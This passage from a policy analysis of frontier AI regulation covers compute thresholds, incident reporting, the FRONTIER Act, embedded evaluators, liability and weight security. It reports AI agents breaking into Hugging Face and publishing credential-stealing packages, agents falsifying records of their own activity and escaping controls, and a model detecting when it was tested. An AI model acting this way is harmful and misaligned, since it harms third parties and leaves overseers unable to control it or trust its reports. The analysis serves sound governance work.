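One reason for the dissatisfaction is that few people can check what a company publishes about itself. The law firm Akerman says neither California nor New York has a clear way to verify that a developer follows its own framework. An earlier draft of California's SB 53, analysed by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, would have required audits from 2030, to allow time for enough auditors to set up in business. New York's legislature passed an audit requirement, but according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), lawmakers quietly removed it after months of negotiations in which industry had heavy influence. Anthropic and OpenAI did not join the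 lobbying campaign against the Illinois law.

Illinois's auditors will check whether a company followed its own framework, which is useful, but a company with a weak framework can pass. After a bad audit, Illinois can fine the developer, but the act gives it no power to take the model off the market. Critics who want that power have turned to Congress, where a draft bill would make much of the three states' regime federal law. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, the bill would also go beyond that regime.

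### Counting the operations

All four laws use training compute to decide which models they cover. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argued that compute was the most suitable measure available because it is quantifiable and rises with a model's capabilities and risks. They wanted it used to identify models that deserve a closer look.

A rule of thumb gives the approximate figure for the main training run:

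FLOP = 6 × parameters × training tokens

The parameters are the model's weights, and the tokens are the words or pieces of words it trains on. For each token, training takes about two operations per weight to produce an output and about four more to work out how the weight should change. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP. That is almost ten times the EU's threshold and 4% below California's.

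The 4% gap would probably disappear because SB 53 also counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward). *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), a critique of compute thresholds by Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, reports an industry estimate that 10 to 20% of the training budget goes to such later training. At 10%, the total in this example would be about 1.07 × 10^26 FLOP, and SB 53 would apply.

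Developers can also dispute what belongs in the total. Training runs often fail and restart from a saved copy, and the statute does not specify whether the lost work counts. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, recommends leaving out repeated computations and abandoned branches. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) objects that developers could use these exclusions to hide large parts of their work from regulators. For a model within a few per cent of the threshold, the accounting method alone could determine whether the law applies.

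### Powerful models below the line

Distillation creates a larger gap than any accounting dispute. Suppose a developer trains a student model with 30 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, many of them generated by a much larger teacher model. The formula gives 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP, about a quarter of the EU's threshold and less than 3% of California's. The teacher used far more computation, but SB 53's definition does not mention computation used to produce training data. Ball and Ramakrishnan list this among the questions any such law would have to settle.

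Later training can have a similar effect. Reinforcement learning has produced large gains in ability with much less computation than pre-training, so two models trained with the same total computation can differ greatly in what they can do. In September 2024, the month of the SB 1047 veto, OpenAI released o1, which it had trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan conclude that SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered o1-mini.

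Training compute also excludes the computation a model uses to answer a question. A customer with a large budget can get better performance from the same weights than the developer's tests showed, or run hundreds of small models in parallel on parts of one task. The model's legal status does not depend on how much computing power the customer buys.

The threshold can also cover too many companies. As chips get cheaper, more companies will use over 10^26 operations to train models that are no longer near the frontier. The $500 million revenue test exempts most of them from the heaviest duties. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, but the legislature would have to change the law.

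### Covering dangerous abilities, or whole companies

A regulator could cover any model with dangerous abilities instead of using training compute as a proxy. The EU Act does this in part. Its legal test is whether a model has "high-impact capabilities". Passing 10^25 FLOP only creates a presumption that it does, and the Commission can designate a model below that line. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that capability can serve as the main trigger. Researchers disagree about how to measure these abilities, and some may appear midway through training, when they are hardest to assess. A developer would also have a reason not to look for them, since finding one would bring it under the law.

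They propose regulating companies instead. Their sample wording would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. They compare AI developers to banks, whose safety can change overnight with the way they run their business. American law can regulate drugs product by product because what a maker does after a drug leaves the factory does not usually make that drug more dangerous. On this view, the many supporters of tight regulation who compare AI to medicines have the wrong kind of law in mind. Ball joined the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy after co-writing the paper.

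A company-wide rule would cover small models and internal ones. It would also cover risks that a model threshold can't, such as a stolen training method, an employee who sabotages safety systems, or two models that are dangerous only in combination. A spending test also has an advantage over California's revenue test, because a laboratory can spend billions of dollars on research before it sells anything.

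A spending test would miss a developer that produces a dangerous model cheaply, and distillation makes this more likely. California's legislators acknowledged in their findings that smaller companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that the state may then need another law. Company-wide rules are a good way to supervise the few firms at the frontier, but they don't cover an open-weight model from a small firm that catches up a few months later.

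### What OpenAI reported, and what it did not

The three state laws and the EU Act depend on developers to report their own incidents. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly and told the AI Office. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation, argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that it is unclear whether EU law required OpenAI to report it.

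The difficulty is that the EU wrote its definition of a "serious incident" for finished AI products and did not adapt it when it added rules for models. An incident counts if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. Only harm to property plausibly fits the break-in, and "property" here seems to mean physical objects. The Commission's guidelines and the Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, add serious cybersecurity breaches to the list, but neither document binds courts.

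It is also uncertain how far the Act applies to a model that has not reached the EU market. An internal model that OpenAI did not intend to release was mainly responsible for the break-in. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI released it on 9 July, while the incident was under way. The Institute for Law & AI thinks Sol's involvement probably brought the whole incident under the Act. If only the internal model had been involved, OpenAI would have had a better argument for staying silent.

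In May 2026 OpenAI agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software packages, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' passwords and other credentials. OpenAI did not report this to the AI Office, and it has not said whether it reported a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. The missing RubyGems report shows that the AI Office can be left unaware of an attack by a frontier developer's agents. It does not prove that OpenAI broke the law, because the unclear definition may partly explain why OpenAI did not report the attack.

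The Commission has published a form for reporting serious model incidents (MLex, *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models*, 2025). Its draft guidance on what counts as serious covers only high-risk AI systems, as Freshfields notes, so it does not settle which model incidents are serious.

California's definition is narrower still. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control counts only if someone dies or is injured. Harm from a catastrophic risk counts only above the thresholds of 50 people or $1 billion. The July break-in met none of these conditions. The remaining category is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Some of OpenAI's agents falsified the records of their own activity, so the incident might qualify, but the developer has to make that judgement about itself.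 New York and Illinois copied the definition. They require reports within 72 hours, compared with California's 15 days, but only for the same narrow set of incidents.

California learns little even from a reportable incident. The developer must give the date, the reason the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use, and a short description. SB 53 does not let the state's Office of Emergency Services demand a technical investigation or warn other developers who may have the same weakness. The quarterly summaries give the state some more information, but they cover only the assessments a company chooses to carry out, so a company that examines its internal models less thoroughly has less to report.

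After the break-in, a California executive order asked state agencies to recommend a wider definition. The Institute for Law & AI wants developers to report events that anyone can recognise, such as a model getting around its controls or carrying out a cyberattack on its own, whether or not anyone is hurt. It would apply this duty to all of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, because it is not publicly known whether the internal model in the July incident had passed 10^26 operations. It would also cover near misses and let the state compel records and testimony. For the EU, it suggests rewarding openness as well, possibly by protecting people who report incidents from sanctions, as aviation does.

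## Proposals for mandatory testing and the power to block a model

California can fine a developer for breaking the rules, but it cannot take a model away, even after the developer reports an alarming incident. Three American proposals from 2026 would give a public authority that power. Anthropic published the first, the Advanced AI Framework, in June, alongside Amodei's essay calling for mandatory outside testing. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the second, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in the House of Representatives on 23 July. Amodei outlined the third, a set of five principles for a stronger law, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) on 30 November.

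None of these proposals is in force. LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed the FRONTIER Act in September as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The bill will expire unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in early January, when Democrats take control of both chambers. Democratic leaders want a law on AI, but Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, thinks the White House may resist one. Amodei's ideas have not been well received outside Anthropic, according to Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*.

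### Licensing, approval and objection

Under a licensing law, a developer needs a licence to build a frontier model, and the regulator judges whether the organisation is fit to hold one, as bank regulators do with new banks. Under an approval law, the regulator must approve each model before it goes on the market, as with new medicines. Under an objection law, a developer may release a model unless the regulator objects.

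The choice between approval and objection matters most when the regulator is slow or unsure. An approval law keeps a model off the market until the regulator has finished examining it, and the delay hurts the developer and its customers. An objection law allows the model's release in the meantime, which exposes the public to any risks the examiners have not yet found.

Obernolte and Trahan's bill relies on objection rather than prior approval. Large developers would only have to register, by filing a disclosure statement like New York's with the Commerce Department every year. The bill requires licences only for the private organisations that would check the developers. Anthropic's framework also lets companies release a model first and answer for it afterwards. Amodei's November outline comes closer to requiring approval, because testing would be compulsory and the government could block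 training, internal use or commercial release, as the Russian news agency Prime reported in *Глава Anthropic предложил пять принципов законодательного регулирования ИИ* (2026).

### From the training plan to withdrawal

Suppose a large developer plans a new frontier model and is subject to the main duties in all three proposals. Before training starts, the developer has to write down what the model might be able to do, judging from smaller models, and what safeguards it will need. Amodei wants a risk assessment like this before every frontier training run and again before a company's own staff use the model. The evidence is weakest before training because the model does not exist yet. The developer also has nothing to appeal at that stage unless the government blocks the run.

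Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who writes as thezvi, supports these assessments but does not see how a law could specify one that an unwilling company could not easily game. Anthropic wrote one safety document to satisfy California's SB 53 and has a separate one for its own policy.

Next, government or licensed private examiners try to get dangerous help out of the finished model, and attack the company's defences to see whether a thief could steal it. It is unclear how far anyone can trust the results, and an approval system also has to settle what happens when testers can't tell whether a model is safe. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, describes a recent case in which OpenAI's Astra model could tell about half the time that it was being tested. The testers told OpenAI they could not say whether Astra was safe, and the company released it anyway. Under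 an approval law, that uncertainty would have kept Astra off the market, whereas under an objection law an official would have had to show that it was dangerous in order to block it.

The developer then has to turn its results into an argument, which engineers call a safety case. It starts with a claim, such as that the model and its safeguards will not help a novice make a biological weapon. The developer breaks this into smaller claims that evidence can support, such as that the model lacks a necessary skill, or that its filters catch dangerous requests and determined attackers have failed to get around them. A reviewer can then focus on the weakest step. Under Anthropic's framework, a developer would make a similar argument in a public risk report every six months. The report would set out how a model could cause a catastrophe, match its abilities to each route and estimate the risk that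 remains after safeguards.

OpenAI adopted safety cases for its own use in November 2026. The company wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it now requires one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release. This comes close to an approval system, except that OpenAI decides whether to approve its own models. Rodriguez notes that in 2025 OpenAI had written into its safety rules that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections. A public authority could refuse to make that exception.

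Outsiders then review the developer's argument. The FRONTIER Act requires the largest companies to hire a licensed "independent verification organization", or verifier, and give it unredacted records and access to staff and systems. The verifier sends its report to the Commerce Department and the company at the same time, so the company cannot soften it first. The company has 14 days to explain what it will fix, and the verifier has another seven to judge whether that is enough. A company that denies access or misrepresents its response faces a fine of up to $1 million a day. The bill sets no fine for declining a recommended correction, though the department's regulations might require some corrections.

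The verifier continues to monitor a model after release. It must report at least every six months, and within seven days if it learns that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds. If it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary decides whether to stop the model.

### How an emergency order would work

The FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary suspend or restrict the development, internal use or release of a model. If the Secretary serves a provisional order on 1 March, the company has until 11 March to ask for a hearing. If it asks on the last day, the Secretary must rule by 10 April. The provisional order expires by 15 April, so to keep the restrictions in place the Secretary must issue a final order with written findings by then. A final order issued on 15 April would last 90 days, until 14 July, and the Secretary could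 renew it on fresh findings.

At the hearing, the Secretary has to show that adequate evidence supports the order, but the Secretary may also appoint the officer who presides. Until the Secretary issues a final order, courts can hear only constitutional claims. They can then review both the provisional and final orders, but can overturn the final one only if it is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. A company could therefore lose 45 days of business before a court looked at the evidence. Ignoring an order can bring fines of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who does so wilfully can face up to ten years in prison.

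An order also covers modified copies of the model and any later model trained in substantial part on its outputs. It therefore covers many of the distilled models that laws based on training compute would miss. But the order binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them, so it would not bind a stranger who had already downloaded the weights. For an open-weight model, the Secretary has to issue the order before the developer publishes the weights. The bill gives the Secretary little warning, because the developer may publish its report on a new model on the day it releases the model.

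Anthropic offers lawmakers a choice of weaker and stronger powers. In one version, the agency has to sue, and a court imposes the remedy. Temporary restrictions are allowed for imminent dangers, but they lapse if the court does not uphold them. This version better protects companies from a hostile official, but it also slows action when the official's concerns are justified.

### Scope, standards and who decides

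| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's framework (June) | Amodei's principles (November) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Over 10^26 operations in training | Over 10^25 | Frontier models |
| Companies under the strictest duties | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Over $500 million a year in AI revenue, or over $1 billion a year on AI research | All frontier developers |
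| Earliest point at which government can act | Development | Deployment | Training |
| Ground for blocking | "Imminent catastrophic risk" | Missing or poor evaluations, or an evaluation that finds a significant risk of catastrophe despite safeguards | Unacceptable risk to society, or abilities that outrun safeguards |
| Who decides | Secretary of Commerce, subject to court review | An agency, possibly only through a court | The government |
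| State laws | Overrides state rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports | Override only if the federal law is at least as strong | Federal law as a minimum |

The differences in scope could matter a great deal to a mid-sized company. If a developer earns $200 million a year, spends $1.5 billion a year on AI research, and trains a model with 5 × 10^25 operations, Anthropic's framework covers it but the FRONTIER Act does not. If it trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, the bill does apply, but only in its lighter form. The company must publish a safety framework and hire an auditor every year to check that it follows the framework. No verifier would assess whether the framework is adequate, because that requirement applies only to the largest companies.

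*The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* points out that the Commerce Department could raise the bill's thresholds but not lower them. If dangerous models are getting cheaper to train, the department would need the power to lower them. Anthropic expects that training such models may get cheaper, and suggests moving to a threshold based on abilities.

The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending". Catastrophic risk means much the same as in the three state laws: a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to a disaster. Read literally, this means the risk has to exist now, while the disaster could be years away. A Secretary who wanted to act could use that reading against many models, but a cautious Secretary or a sceptical judge might insist on the stricter, ordinary meaning of "imminent" and require signs of an attack. The bill's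 effect would depend heavily on which reading prevailed, and Congress could settle the question by adding a sentence to the bill.

Verifiers would instead have to ask whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If a model had $200 billion in expected benefits and a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in harm, the expected harm would be $100 billion and the model would pass, even if a $5 billion precaution could halve the danger. Under a better test, verifiers would also ask whether the developer had taken the precautions that were worth their cost.

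Anthropic's framework would put more weight on the outside evaluator. Under one of its options, the agency could not act on its own view of the risk. It could act only if the company's assessment or the independent evaluation found significant danger, or if there was a procedural failure, such as an evaluator who was unqualified or did not get enough time. This would stop an official from inventing a danger to punish an unpopular company, but it would also stop the official from acting on a danger that a qualified evaluator had missed.

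By November, Amodei was asking for a wider power. His principles would let the government intervene during training and internal use, while the June remedies applied to deployment. The July break-in at Hugging Face, carried out mainly by an internal model, is a strong argument for the change. The FRONTIER Act also covers internal use, but the Secretary could use this emergency power only after learning that something was wrong.

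The bill would also be slow to take effect. If its sponsors reintroduced it in the next Congress and it became law on 1 March 2027, the department would have until late August to write its rules. If the first verifier got its licence that December, the largest developers would have another year to hire a verifier, and the first report could arrive as late as mid-2029. The department's new office would also need money and staff, but the bill provides no funding apart from fees to cover the cost of registration. It creates the office's head, an Under Secretary for AI Security, in a single definition.

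### The wait before a model helps build its successor

Amodei's fourth principle would limit recursive self-improvement by barring any new model significantly more capable than earlier ones from working on future models for 60 to 90 days. An agency could extend the wait, which would give people time to study the model before it helped shape the next one. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article on a partisan site hostile to the plan, reports that Amodei likens the wait to the control rod in a nuclear reactor, which keeps a chain reaction from running away.

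Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the delay that exempts safety research. Amodei argues that even a short delay stops a new model from immediately starting work on its successor, and says the company may lengthen the delay, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

A wait slows research by less than its full length, because engineers can carry on with the previous model. If the old model lets them work at a fraction s of the speed the new one would allow, a wait of w days costs them:

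delay = w × (1 − s)

Suppose the new model would double the speed of research (s = 0.5), and its successor would take 120 days without any wait. Anthropic's 14-day wait would add seven days, or about 6%. A 60-day wait would add 30 days (25%), and a 90-day wait would add 45 days (38%).

The same rule has more effect as research speeds up. If the successor would take only 30 days, a 60-day wait would double that to 60 days, while a 14-day wait would still add only a week. These figures are invented and real research is less regular, but they suggest that Anthropic's rule gives its staff time to examine a new model without slowing research much. A wait of 60 to 90 days would slow it substantially, mainly in the dangerous case where AI has made research very fast.

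Some critics think the plan is too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that AI safety experts expect it would fail to stop the most dangerous advances. Representative Greg Casar wants to ban AI that people cannot control, and has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to do so. This criticism applies to any fixed wait, which ends whether or not anyone has understood the model. The agency's power to extend the wait therefore matters more than the choice between 60 and 90 days. A developer might also avoid the rule by improving its models in many small steps, none large enough to count.

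Other critics suspect Anthropic of wanting its rivals to slow down. Amodei writes that the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so a wait of up to three months could use up most of a company's lead. A company therefore has good reason to want a law that binds everyone, whether it believes in waiting or is behind its rivals. Anthropic, whose shares began trading on 19 November, has postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January. Amodei says it did so to improve security and alignment, and that no incident prompted the delay. Some commentators replied that the company had simply missed its schedule.

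Amodei's fifth principle would let the government control the pace of the whole industry. The government could cap the computing power that companies spend on AI research, or block models that reach certain abilities without a matching improvement in safety. Prime reports that Amodei prefers blocking models because a company could then speed up its work by making its models safer. A cap would slow careful and careless companies equally. But blocking models would require someone to decide which safeguards match which abilities, while a cap would only require measuring how much computing power companies use.

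### Government examiners or competing private ones

Anthropic thinks a government agency should ideally be able to do the evaluations itself. An agency does not depend on developers for income, and it can use classified knowledge about weapons. Britain's AISI already tests frontier models, although it has no power to block them. An agency would have trouble getting the expertise it needs, because most of the people who understand these systems best work for the companies that build them.

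The FRONTIER Act would rely on private verifiers instead. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, set out the idea behind this approach in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). Under their proposal, the government decides what outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve them. Each developer must buy oversight from one of these regulators, and the regulators compete to find cheaper and better methods. The government supervises them and can take away their licences. Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* praises the bill for using the industry's specialists and leaving the Commerce Department to step in only when a risk is imminent. Fathom, a group that campaigns for independent verification, also welcomed the bill.

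The weakness of such a market is that developers choose and pay their own verifiers, so a verifier can win customers by being lenient as well as by being cheap and thorough. The bill requires verifiers to show that they are independent of the AI industry, and the department must revoke a verifier's licence if models it passed turn out to be inadequately protected. A verifier can keep its licence if it proves that it identified the problem, recommended an adequate correction and was ignored, which gives verifiers a strong reason to put their doubts in writing.

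Lawsuits would add little pressure on verifiers to be careful. The bill shields them from claims over a catastrophe unless their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury, and a verifier that followed the rules cannot be guilty of wilful misconduct. A careless verifier would therefore risk losing almost nothing except its licence. The shield may still be necessary to get anyone to take the work, because one disaster could cost more than a small firm will ever earn.

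Anthropic suggests stronger remedies for what it calls "evaluator shopping". A government agency could rate evaluators on how rigorous they are and assign the best ones to developers at random. A shared industry fund could pay them, and former evaluators might have to wait before taking a job with a developer. Random assignment, which the FRONTIER Act does not include, goes furthest because evaluators would not have to please developers to be chosen.

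Examinations also differ in depth. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes four levels of assurance, from an audit of particular systems over a limited period to continuous verification that would hold up even if the company were trying to deceive its auditors. The FRONTIER Act's annual compliance audits belong towards the lower end of that scale, while its verifiers would reach higher because they have continuing access. An auditor who visits once a year could hardly enforce a waiting period, because someone has to see what a new model is working on during those weeks.

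### Evaluators inside the companies

For that reason Amodei wants evaluators to work inside the companies year-round, as government examiners do at the largest American banks. They would have access similar to an employee's. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, they would check whether a company follows its stated practices, report incidents and help assess the training process as well as the finished model. An embedded evaluator could notice that staff had skipped a test or switched off a monitor, which a report written for outsiders might leave out.

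Anthropic committed to this arrangement in September 2026, and OpenAI followed. In October Anthropic agreed to let METR, the nonprofit evaluator, assess its models and safety practices. METR reported in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the gain probably came from AI helping with the research. It also found that Anthropic had understated the acceleration in its August risk report. Outsiders could not have learned this from the documents that state laws require.

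But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so readers have to take much of the finding on trust. The companies have also given less access than they promised. Mowshowitz calls the commitment excellent but writes that neither company gives evaluators everything an employee would see, because both have trade secrets to protect and full access is expensive and inconvenient.

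Bank examiners are in a stronger position than METR because the law entitles them to see a bank's records. METR works at Anthropic by invitation, and an evaluator who has to ask for each document may hesitate to publish something that would make the next request harder. Amodei's proposal would legally require every frontier developer to give evaluators access. Anthropic's June framework would also bar companies from restricting what evaluators publish, except to protect confidential information. The dispute over trade secrets would continue, but a company could no longer settle it alone.

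## Liability, security of model weights and chip controls

Approval and objection laws depend on someone judging a model before it does harm, but other rules need less foresight. Liability makes a developer pay for harm after it happens, security rules protect model weights from theft, and chip controls limit who can train or run a large model.

### What a victim has to prove

If an AI agent broke into a hospital's network and patients died, their families could sue the developer for negligence, the ordinary American claim for accidental harm. *Panel* (Keith, 2026), an account of a Washington discussion of rogue agents, lists what they would have to prove: a duty of care, a failure to take reasonable precautions, an injury that the law recognises, and a causal link between the failure and the injury. The failure is especially hard to prove because most of the evidence is in the developer's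 training records and logs.

Under strict liability, the families would still have to prove that the model caused the deaths, but not that anyone had been careless. American courts apply this rule to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. The Future of Life Institute (2026) wants legislators to extend the rule to frontier AI, which the Institute considers highly risky even with safeguards.

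Product liability is a third route, in which the victim shows that a product was defective. It is hard to apply when the developer has never sold the model, as with the internal model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in.

Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, defends negligence because it takes more account of benefits to other people than strict liability does. Suppose a carefully built model brings society $10 billion in benefits and $3 billion in expected harm, but its developer earns only $2 billion from it. Under strict liability, the developer would expect to lose money by releasing it, although society would gain. Under negligence, a developer that had taken reasonable care could release it without being liable for the harm.

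To deal with the problem of proof, Ramakrishnan would let a case reach the jury when a model behaves much as a human criminal would, even without further evidence of carelessness. This would help the hospital's families, and the developer could still defend itself by showing what precautions it took.

### Charging for disasters no company could pay for

Neither rule works well when the damage exceeds everything the developer owns. In the earlier example of a $1 trillion firm, $45 billion of the expected harm fell on people who could never collect compensation for it. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, calls for three legal changes to make AI companies answer for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (2026). His forthcoming paper, *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, combines strict liability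 with punitive damages, which are payments beyond the victim's loss.

His idea is to collect the missing money in smaller cases. When a model causes an accident that its developer can afford, and the same conduct could have led to a catastrophe, the court adds a sum for the catastrophe that did not happen. In a simplified form:

punitive damages = uncompensated expected harm / probability of a smaller accident

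If the firm in the example had a 10% chance of causing a smaller accident, the court would have to add $450 billion to the damages. The firm would then expect to pay the missing $45 billion, and would have a reason to buy precautions worth that much to society. But if that chance were only 3%, the sum would be $1.5 trillion, more than the firm is worth. The proposal therefore depends on smaller accidents being much more common than catastrophes, having the same causes, and happening first.

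American law is another obstacle, because courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards more than nine times the victim's loss would be constitutional. If the smaller accident did $1 billion of damage, a $450 billion award would be 450 times the loss. A jury would also have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never occurred.

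### Compulsory insurance

A legislature could instead require developers to buy liability insurance before they release a model. An insurer has its own money at stake, so it has reason to charge careless developers more or refuse to cover them. But insurers base premiums on past losses, and there has been no AI catastrophe to base them on. The losses could also come all at once.

Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1% chance per year of an AI accident costing $10 million. If the accidents are unrelated, their insurer will pay about $100 million in an average year and only rarely more than $200 million. If all the companies use the same model and a single flaw causes all the accidents at once, the average is still $100 million, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the remaining year. It would need about 50 times as much capital to provide the same cover.

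The panel that Keith describes discussed the Price-Anderson Act, the 1957 American law on nuclear accidents, as a model. Reactor owners buy private insurance of about $500 million per site, and if an accident costs more, all of them contribute to a pool. The two layers together provide roughly $16 billion, which is the limit of the owners' liability, and Congress decides what to do about any costs beyond that. A similar AI pool would have only a handful of large contributors, and $16 billion is 0.16% of the $10 trillion disaster in the example, so insurance is better suited to the hospital break-in than to a pandemic.

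### Two bills on rogue agents

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new rules. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the former White House adviser David Sacks think existing liability law works better than regulation. Legal experts doubt that existing law covers AI agents. The main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to show when no person told the agent to attack. Weil warned that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human "and yet no one could be liable under current law".

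Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act in October 2026 to fill part of this gap. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, developers would face civil and criminal liability if they had reason to know that an agent could hack and failed to add reasonable safeguards. People who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage would also be liable. Federal and state attorneys general could ask a court to stop an offender, which would be a slow way to block a dangerous agent.

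Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would go further than Hawley and Murphy's bill by making developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that it would also make it easier for third parties to sue. Neither proposal is law. If enacted, Trahan's draft would give the hospital's families a stronger claim than Hawley and Murphy's bill, under which a developer with good safeguards would have a defence.

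Contracts can affect who pays for harm caused by AI. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) describes a large AI provider whose terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Such a term does not ordinarily stop an injured third party from suing the developer, but it can mean that a small customer ultimately pays the damages. The Future of Life Institute has drafted a model bill that would void these clauses for frontier developers.

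### The suits against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the state calls the July break-in "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. The state says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified.

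California argues that OpenAI misled the public and created a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with the public's rights. It is not suing for negligence. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits it made from them. Courts have disagreed about how far nuisance law extends. A California appeals court applied it to makers of lead paint in 2017, while Oklahoma's supreme court refused in 2021 to apply it to an opioid manufacturer.

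A win for California on nuisance could establish that a court may intervene in how a company tests a model before anyone buys it. A finding that the attack was foreseeable would also help later claimants against other developers, who have now had the same warning. Even without a ruling, the state could use the lawsuit to obtain internal records, which it accuses OpenAI of withholding. But a trial court's decision would not bind other courts, and a settlement might leave the legal questions open. If California won only on deception, a company could protect itself from similar claims by promising less. The case also can't show whether liability would work after a catastrophe, because the July attack did limited damage.

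Florida was the first state to sue OpenAI over ChatGPT. It brought ten counts, including negligence and strict liability, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. Florida also wants to hold Sam Altman personally liable, according to the Florida Attorney General's complaint. At least eight other states are suing too, alleging that ChatGPT harms children, encourages paranoia and coaches people to hurt themselves or others. OpenAI says it has built protections for children into the product.

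These suits could determine whether strict liability applies to a chatbot and whether its developer is responsible when a user commits the harmful act. Florida cites the alleged use of ChatGPT by the man accused of a mass shooting at Florida State University. That alleged use resembles, on a smaller scale, the misuse that supporters of tight regulation fear. A ruling on that claim would do little to clarify who is liable when an AI agent causes harm without anyone directing it.

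### Why lawsuits and regulation need each other

Bessent and Sacks treat liability as a substitute for regulation. Ramakrishnan thinks liability alone would be inadequate and in some respects perverse. A company that looks for dangers in its own models produces documents that victims can later use against it, so the threat of lawsuits discourages it from looking and from publishing what it finds. Ramakrishnan therefore wants government bodies or neutral experts to have the power to ensure that developers investigate and reduce risks.

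Regulation, by contrast, can miss dangers that examiners haven't thought to test for. Liability gives developers a reason to fix dangers that no rule mentions, and it covers harm far below the state disclosure laws' thresholds of 50 deaths or $1 billion. Trahan evidently sees regulation and liability as compatible, since she introduced the FRONTIER Act with Obernolte before drafting the CLAIM Act.

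Lawmakers would still have to decide whether obeying the regulator protects a company from lawsuits. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Liability Report* (2025) compares ordinary liability, immunity for companies that adopt safeguards, and a fund that compensates victims regardless of fault. It favours exploring combinations of the three. Full immunity would remove companies' incentive to do better than the rules require, and would be particularly risky early on, when the rules are likely to be wrong.

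Liability also requires someone to sue. *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, an article in Harvard Magazine, describes a proposal to treat AI systems the way medieval English law treated animals, based on how dangerous they are and whether anyone owns them. An open model that thousands of people have copied and changed is like a fox, which has no owner to sue. A stolen model may have no reachable owner either.

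### Protecting the weights

A thief who copies a model's weights escapes every rule that binds its developer. The thief can ignore a waiting period and run the model after the government has ordered the developer to stop. If the thief is a foreign state, American courts are unlikely to make it pay damages. An approval system for closed models therefore depends on keeping their weights secure.

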